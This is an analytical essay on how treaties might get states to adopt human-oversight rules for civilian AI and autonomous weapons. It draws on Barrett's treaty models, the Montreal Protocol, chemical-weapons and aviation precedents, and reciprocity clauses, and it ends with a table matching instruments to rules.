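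Other countries gain little from an understanding between Trump and Xi. It does not apply, for example, to the Russian drones attacking Ukraine's cities. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said of the three-way summit that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". He was talking about the leaders' hostility to international courts, but smaller states might say the same of a private arrangement on autonomous weapons. Such an arrangement could even hurt them if the two governments cited it as proof that nobody needs a treaty. American diplomats were in Geneva resisting binding rules the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and there is no report that either country raised the leaders' principle there.

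Washington and Beijing would also find it difficult to give up any weapon altogether while other countries remain outside the agreement. The Pentagon is planning for a war in Europe as well as in the Pacific, and it could move drones bought to fight Russia to a base near Taiwan within days. China has a disputed border with India. A rule about what each army may own would therefore have to account for enemies who never agreed to it.

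A rule about what the two countries may do to *each other* would avoid that problem. They could promise in writing that a human will approve each attack on the other's forces or territory, with an exception for shooting down incoming missiles and drones. That would cover the single strike and the boat that fires back, which the word "major" leaves in doubt, and it would let both countries keep using their drones against others. The promise probably wouldn't last long in a war between them, since the submarine rule of 1936 didn't last in wartime either. But it would matter most before a war, when a machine's mistake could start one.

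China would find it awkward to refuse, because it has so often said that AI must always remain under human control. The United States might be more reluctant, because it expects in its new targeting doctrine that it may need completely autonomous systems. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could start there by publishing the sentence that Bessent says they have already agreed on.

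## How could members make joining pay, or staying out cost?

Countries that adopt a human-oversight rule for civilian AI can make staying out expensive by closing their markets to firms from countries without the rule. For weapons, hardly any trade penalty would outweigh a major power's fear of losing a war. A weapons treaty would do better to make joining less risky, for example by binding a state only after its rival has joined, although such terms also make the treaty easier to abandon.

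### Why voluntary groups stay small

Treaties without rewards or penalties tend to attract few members, even when everyone would gain from cooperating. Barrett (1994) reached this result in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, using two models of treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In both models, when many countries share a resource, a treaty achieves little more than the countries would without cooperating.

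A later paper, *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), shows why with an example. Suppose ten countries each decide whether to contribute to something that benefits them all. Each country can keep 5 for itself or give it up to add 2 to every country's payoff, including its own. Each gets 5 if none contribute and 20 if all ten do.

In this example with ten countries, only three will form a lasting group. Each member gets 6. If one left, the other two would get only 4 each by continuing to cooperate, so they would stop, and the leaver would get 5. A group of four would not last, because each member would get 8 but could get 11 by leaving while the other three continued. With three members, the seven outsiders get 11 each. If there were a hundred countries, full cooperation would give each of them 200, but the lasting group would still have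 only three members.

Raising the benefit of each contribution makes the voluntary group smaller, so the group is smallest when countries would gain most from full cooperation. If each contribution adds 4 to every country's payoff instead of 2, full cooperation among ten countries gives each 40, but only two join, because two are enough to make contributing worthwhile. If each contribution adds only 1.2, full cooperation gives each country 12, and five join.

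Members stay in an agreement because the others threaten to cut back their own efforts if they leave. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes this as a carrot and a stick. Members vaccinate more when a country joins and less when one leaves, although vaccinating less also hurts them.

If states are in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by staying out of a human-oversight rule, whatever the others do. If they are in an assurance game, each will join willingly once enough others have, and the difficulty is getting enough of them to join together.

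### Waiting until enough states have joined

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states, or certain states, have joined. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to the UN Environment Programme's page *Article 16*, the protocol could take effect on 1 January 1989 only if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. Ratification by a large consumer therefore counted for more than ratification by a small one. The protocol took effect on schedule.

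A clause that delays a treaty's entry into force until enough countries have joined lets a government ratify early without the risk of being bound alone. Barrett and Dannenberg would set the threshold at the tipping point, the membership above which every outsider does better by joining. A prisoner's dilemma has no such point, because each country does better by staying out however many others join.

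The entry-into-force clause of a weapons treaty can count states or weapons. The mine ban needed ratification by any 40 states, so it took effect quickly but gave no assurance to a country whose dangerous neighbour stayed out. Counting weapons would give that assurance, but it would also let states that stayed out block the treaty. If a treaty required ratification by states that together owned two thirds of the world's armed drones, and the United States, China and Russia owned 40% of them, those three could prevent it from ever taking effect by not joining. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 can be blocked in the same way because it needs 44 named states to ratify, and it is still not in force.

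A better model may be the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from Latin America in 1967. Its conditions for taking effect were demanding, including ratification by every state in the region. But any state could waive them for itself, so most of the region accepted the ban at once. Brazil ratified without a waiver and accepted the treaty in full only in 1994, after it and Argentina had begun inspecting each other's nuclear plants.

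In the same way, Norway could accept a human-oversight rule for weapons immediately, while Poland could ratify it on condition that Russia did too. The drawback is that such a condition may not be met for decades. Brazil ratified a treaty that did not bind it until 26 years later, and in the meantime Brazil and Argentina each ran a nuclear programme that worried the other. Poland might wait at least as long for Russia.

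Civilian rules rarely need such a clause. For example, a country that requires human review of loan decisions protects its own borrowers immediately, whether or not other countries join.

### Refusing to trade the regulated thing

The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Its *Article 4*, as published by UNEP, required members to stop importing the original list of chemicals from non-members from 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-members from 1993. Members were also to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-members. They had to discourage exports to non-members of technology for making the chemicals, and could not give new subsidies or credits for such exports.

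Each new member reduced the market open to outsiders. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point after which countries had little choice but to join. In 1990 the members also created a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for help with the cost.

The protocol's trade ban had an exception that would suit a human-oversight rule. Members could trade normally with a non-member if a meeting of the members found that the country fully complied and had submitted data to show it. A government that disliked signing treaties could therefore avoid the ban by doing what the protocol required.

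Members never extended the ban to goods made *with* the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent. They had promised to consider doing so, but in 1993, according to UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they concluded that it was "not feasible" at that stage. A finished board carries no trace of the solvent, so customs officers cannot test for it as they can with a refrigerator that contains the chemical.

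Human oversight is likewise part of how a product is made. Inspecting a shirt doesn't reveal whether a person or a program dismissed the worker who sewed it. A country can regulate the hiring software that employers use within its borders, but it would have trouble excluding goods from foreign factories that use such software without human review.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly bans some trade in weapons ingredients. Since 2000, members may trade the chemicals on its second list, which have some industrial uses, only with one another. American chemical companies stood to lose export sales if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The United States and China both ratified it in the last days before it took effect in 1997.

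But the trade ban did not bring in Egypt, Israel or North Korea, which worried more about their enemies than their chemical industries. Syria joined in 2013, when it faced the threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack on its own civilians. Lost sales can persuade a government whose companies want to trade and whose army has little use for the weapon, but they have much less influence if the army thinks it needs the weapon.

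Autonomous drones are also harder to keep from countries outside the treaty than nerve-gas ingredients are. Their cameras, motors and small processors are ordinary goods, and China makes a large share of them. If treaty members stopped trading these parts with China, the members would probably run short of drones before China did.

### A tariff on everything else

Members can also tax goods that have nothing to do with the rule. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus analysed a "climate club", whose members tax carbon at home and put a tariff on imports from countries that don't. Barrett and Dannenberg report that in his simulations the club attracted every country, some or none, depending on the levels of the carbon tax and tariff. Countries have more financial reason to join when the tariff is high and the carbon tax is low.

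The results depend heavily on the assumption that outsiders have agreed beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg think such a promise would not be credible.

Suppose a country trades equally with 20 others, a tariff from any one of them would cost it $1 billion a year in lost trade, and adopting the rule would cost it $4 billion a year. If members lose nothing by imposing tariffs on outsiders, and outsiders can't retaliate, the country joins once five of its partners have, because staying out would then cost it $5 billion a year.

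If outsiders retaliate, every member is in a tariff war with every outsider. When *k* of the 20 partners have joined, staying out costs the country *k* billion, while joining costs 4 billion plus 20 − *k* billion from tariff wars with the partners that haven't joined. The country joins only if *k* is more than 12, so the club needs 13 partners instead of five. If China and the United States accounted for eight of the 20 equal shares of the country's trade and both stayed out, the club could never reach 13.

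Barrett and Dannenberg find that, when countries can retaliate, linking trade to the rule creates at best a coordination game, in which a club with no members is as stable as a full one. A country that acts first is worst off, because it bears the cost of the rule and faces a tariff war with every other country.

They tested this in a laboratory experiment. In one version, a single player's vote was enough to link trade to the common good, while in the other, the link took effect only if a majority as large as the tipping point voted for it. Players attempted the link more often when one vote was enough, but it succeeded less often. Overall, players did better with the majority requirement. A club should therefore hold back its tariffs until it has enough members, which is another reason for a minimum-participation clause.

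A tariff on steel and wine would be a strange punishment for lacking a civilian rule such as a law on automated dismissals. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, even though climate change harms every country. By contrast, when a German bank's foreign competitor uses a machine to refuse a loan in its home market, the refusal does no harm in Germany.

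The tariffs are too small to make a country keep human operators for its weapons. Suppose the example country's generals think that keeping them would raise its yearly chance of losing a war by 2.5 percentage points, and that defeat would cost $1,000 billion. The expected cost of joining is then $25 billion a year. Staying out would cost only $20 billion, even if all 20 partners had joined, so the country would pay the tariffs and keep weapons that have no human operators.

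### Certifying countries instead of companies

Aviation offers a more precise penalty. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines but does not impose penalties. The American aviation authority can use the results to bar all of a country's airlines from the United States. The EU has related rules, as does China, which accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet the UN agency's minimum standards.

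Trager, Harack and colleagues propose a similar organisation for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It would certify whole countries, checking whether each had adopted the common standards and could enforce them. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Their proposal mainly concerns the most advanced AI models, but they think it could apply more broadly.

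For a human-oversight rule, auditors would ask whether a country's law requires human review, whether the regulator has the staff to check compliance, and whether it has ever fined anyone. A company from an uncertified country would lose its foreign customers even if it employed plenty of reviewers. That would give it a strong reason to lobby its own government for the law, as American chemical makers did. The EU's existing rules create no such pressure, because a foreign firm can comply in Europe and ignore human oversight at home.

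Small countries could join without building a regulator from scratch. If they asked, the organisation would monitor their companies, while their own governments would still punish offenders.

Trager and colleagues also suggest a way to stop members from leaving enforcement to others. A country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. Enforcement would then be automatic unless members acted together to avoid it. But if the United States withdrew, a country that sold most of its software there would have to ban American AI products or lose its own certificate. It might leave too, and the remaining members would face the same choice with one fewer market in the scheme. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few key markets could set off such a cascade.

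Like the Montreal Protocol, the scheme is hard to apply to goods based on how they were made. An inspector can't easily tell whether an uncertified country's AI helped to design a car. The scheme would work best for products that are themselves AI systems, such as hiring software, and worst for ordinary goods.

Trager and colleagues exclude from their proposal AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, expecting arms control to be slower and harder. National laws mostly exclude these uses too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions like the EU's for defence and national security recur across the countries it examined, and that the rules for those fields are often unpublished. An auditor could hardly certify a country's compliance with unpublished rules.

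Withholding advanced chips puts strong pressure on a country, since only a few countries can make them. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls concentrate chips in fewer places, which reduces the number of governments whose cooperation a treaty on advanced AI would need. But neither a loan-scoring program nor a tank-hunting drone needs the best chips. Withholding them would punish a country for lacking human oversight, but it would not make it any harder for the country to run such systems without that oversight.

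### What allies buy, sell and allow on their soil

Allies can act sooner than a treaty organisation because each already decides what it buys. Public hospitals and job centres in several countries could agree to buy only software that a trained employee can overrule, and to assign an employee to do so. Defence ministries could likewise order only drones that wait for human approval. The civilian condition would probably achieve more. A drone maker could install the approval step for these customers and leave it out for others at almost no cost, whereas a public employer that wrote the condition into its contracts would at least control its own decisions.

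Joint export limits could slow the spread of operator-free weapons to third countries. A group of governments has restricted sales of long-range missiles and their parts since 1987. Trager and colleagues note that such groups share information on sensitive sales and follow a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer refused by one member from turning to another.

China's response to that missile group is somewhat encouraging, because pressure did get a promise from it. The United States sanctioned Chinese companies in 1991 over missile sales to Pakistan, and the next year China promised to follow the group's guidelines in return for the removal of the sanctions. But the promise wasn't reliable, and Washington imposed new sanctions in 1993, again over sales to Pakistan. The promise also covered only China's sales, not the missiles its own army owned.

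An ally can also set conditions on the use of its territory. In 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by an American destroyer because Washington would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States kept its policy of silence and suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand the following year. A host country that banned operator-free drones from American bases would face the same difficulty, since nobody can tell from the outside whether a drone has an operator. It would also have to decide how much American protection it would give up for the ban. New Zealand is far from any likely invader, so it could safely give up more than Poland or Japan could.

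### If the rival stops, so may we

A reciprocity clause lets a member suspend the rule if its rival breaks or abandons it. In the assurance game, a state that sees a 40% chance of its rival keeping human oversight expects a payoff of −3.0 if it keeps its own oversight unconditionally and −2.8 if it removes it at once. It would expect −2.4 if it could keep oversight until the rival dropped the rule and then immediately drop it too. The clause therefore makes joining the better choice for a state that distrusts its rival.

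The 1925 Geneva Protocol on poison gas is the best precedent for a reciprocal rule. Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted it on the condition that it bound them only towards other members, and that they could answer a gas attack with gas. In the Second World War all three fought Germany, which also had large stocks, and neither side used gas on the battlefield in any systematic way. But Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, where the victims could not retaliate with gas. Reciprocity protects states that can retaliate and does little for the rest, so a small country without advanced drones would get less protection from such a rule than it might expect when signing.

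The gas protocol banned only the use of gas, and its members kept factories and stockpiles ready for retaliation. Under a conditional human-oversight rule, each army would likewise want to build, test and train with an operator-free mode in case its rival changed course. The rule would therefore be much weaker than a ban on possessing weapons that can operate without a human, but it may also be more acceptable to China, which Human Rights Watch listed as supporting a ban on use only.

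A protocol under the CCW would already be partly conditional on the other side accepting it. Under Article 7 of the convention, when one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it remain bound in their relations with one another. On the usual reading, a protocol that Russia had refused would not bind Finland in its conduct toward Russia. The mine ban forbids its members to use mines against anyone, which is a large part of why Russia's neighbours left it. Supporters who want to negotiate a new treaty outside the CCW could keep the Article 7 condition.

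Suspending the rule in response to a suspected breach is dangerous when nobody can reliably check compliance. If two states both keep the rule, but each has a 10% chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other has dropped it, the chance that neither makes this mistake is 81% in one year and about 35% over five years. The rule would probably collapse in that time even though nobody had broken it. Requiring sealed records or a finding by a neutral panel before a suspension would reduce such errors, but it would also leave an honest state exposed for longer after a real breach.

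A treaty can limit the damage by restricting what a member may suspend. If the rival removes operators from attacks on radars, the member could do the same for radars but not for vehicles in towns, and only against that rival. The suspension would end when the rival started following the rule again.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the exit terms of earlier treaties. Several nuclear agreements let a party leave if extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, partly because of the danger of missiles from states that had never been parties. A treaty between two powers can therefore fail partly because of a third. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is stricter. It requires twelve months' notice, and a state at war cannot leave until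 the conflict ends.

Finke would include a withdrawal clause in a treaty limiting the computing power for AI training, but only because an outsider might catch up. He suggests four months' notice, since the fastest construction of a large AI data centre took about that long, and members should be able to resume before an outsider overtakes them. The same reasoning gives a far too short notice period for drones, because a rival that can remove the approval step overnight would leave a member a few hours to respond. The other members would want months of warning before a member left. Treaty drafters could meet both needs by allowing quick, limited suspension against a violator and requiring long notice for withdrawal.

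### Would Beijing or Washington give way?

Suppose the members were the EU, Brazil and most of the other states that want a treaty. They could withhold access to their civilian AI markets from the United States and China, whose companies want their customers. But the United States has no general federal law on human review and would probably fail an audit. If members then banned American AI products, European banks and hospitals that already run on American software would suffer first. The United States could respond with tariffs, and few people would expect Europe to hold out for long. A ban that exempted compliant companies would be more credible, but it would put less pressure on the American government.

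China would be easier to penalise, because Europe depends less on Chinese AI, and easier to satisfy, because China already gives people a right to refuse some fully automated decisions and could meet a modest standard by changing little. But a penalty wouldn't persuade China to join unless it believed that a good audit would get it admitted. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts bodies open to all states with clubs of like-minded states, such as the Global Partnership on AI, which its founders based on shared democratic values. China has also promoted its own cooperation organisation, and countries that failed one audit might look there for a more lenient one.

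On weapons, members have less to withhold. China already can't buy the world's most advanced chip-making machines, which are made in the Netherlands, or the best American chips, so members can't threaten to cut them off. Offering to lift some of these restrictions in exchange for a human-oversight rule would be an incentive. But Washington restricts the chips because it fears China's military progress in general, and it would hardly supply them in return for a promise about drones that it couldn't check.

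The 2025 tariff dispute suggests how China would respond to a larger penalty. The United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China answered with high tariffs and limits on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and within about a month both governments had sharply cut the new tariffs. Since a penalty of that size from China's largest rival led to a truce without making China give in, a coalition of smaller economies is unlikely to change how the Chinese army uses AI by imposing a tariff of a few per cent.

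Europeans could put pressure on the United States by threatening to buy fewer American weapons. Buying fewer would hurt American manufacturers, but also the Europeans, who need those weapons while Russia is at war with neighbouring Ukraine. The Pentagon wants autonomous forces for a possible war in the Pacific and would be unlikely to give them up to protect sales in Europe.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a far more demanding treaty, also starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions against open violators. It still lists countries outside the agreement among the main threats to it. The paper therefore proposes starting with transparency measures and building up in stages, since the political will for the full agreement does not yet exist.

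Washington and Beijing each want the other's restraint most in exchange for their own, and the other members can't supply that. But they can write a treaty that each power could ratify on condition that the other did, so that neither would have to go first. That could be enough if both are in an assurance game, where each prefers to comply as long as the other does. If both would rather cheat even when the other complies, no tariff or treaty clause that the members can offer is likely to bring them in.

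### Which instruments suit which rule

| Instrument | Best precedent | Civilian AI | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum participation | Montreal Protocol; Tlatelolco | Seldom needed | Useful if each state can name the rival it is waiting for |
| Trade ban on the regulated item | Montreal Protocol; chemical weapons | Suits AI products, not goods made with AI | Weak, because drone parts are ordinary goods |
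| General tariff | None; simulations and an experiment | Out of proportion | Too small to outweigh the risk of defeat |
| Certification of countries | Aviation | Best fit, with an exception for outsiders that comply | Military systems excluded |
| Purchasing and export terms | Missile export controls | Easy to start with public bodies | Can slow sales to third countries |
| Reciprocity and exit | Gas protocol of 1925 | Little use, since a rival's laxity does no harm at home | Best fit, if suspension is limited |

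For civilian AI, governments could begin with public purchasing and add certification once enough of them had comparable laws. Importers would need time to find other suppliers, so governments would be wise to announce the trade restrictions several years before they applied.

A weapons treaty like this would ban using weapons without the required human control, but not possessing them. States could accept it at once or wait until a named rival did, and a member could suspend it only against a violator and only for the type of target involved. Wealthier members could help poorer ones pay for radio links that resist jamming, so that armies would lose less by keeping their operators. The ozone fund similarly paid for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Poland could sign such a treaty without trusting Russia, though the treaty would require much less than campaigners want.
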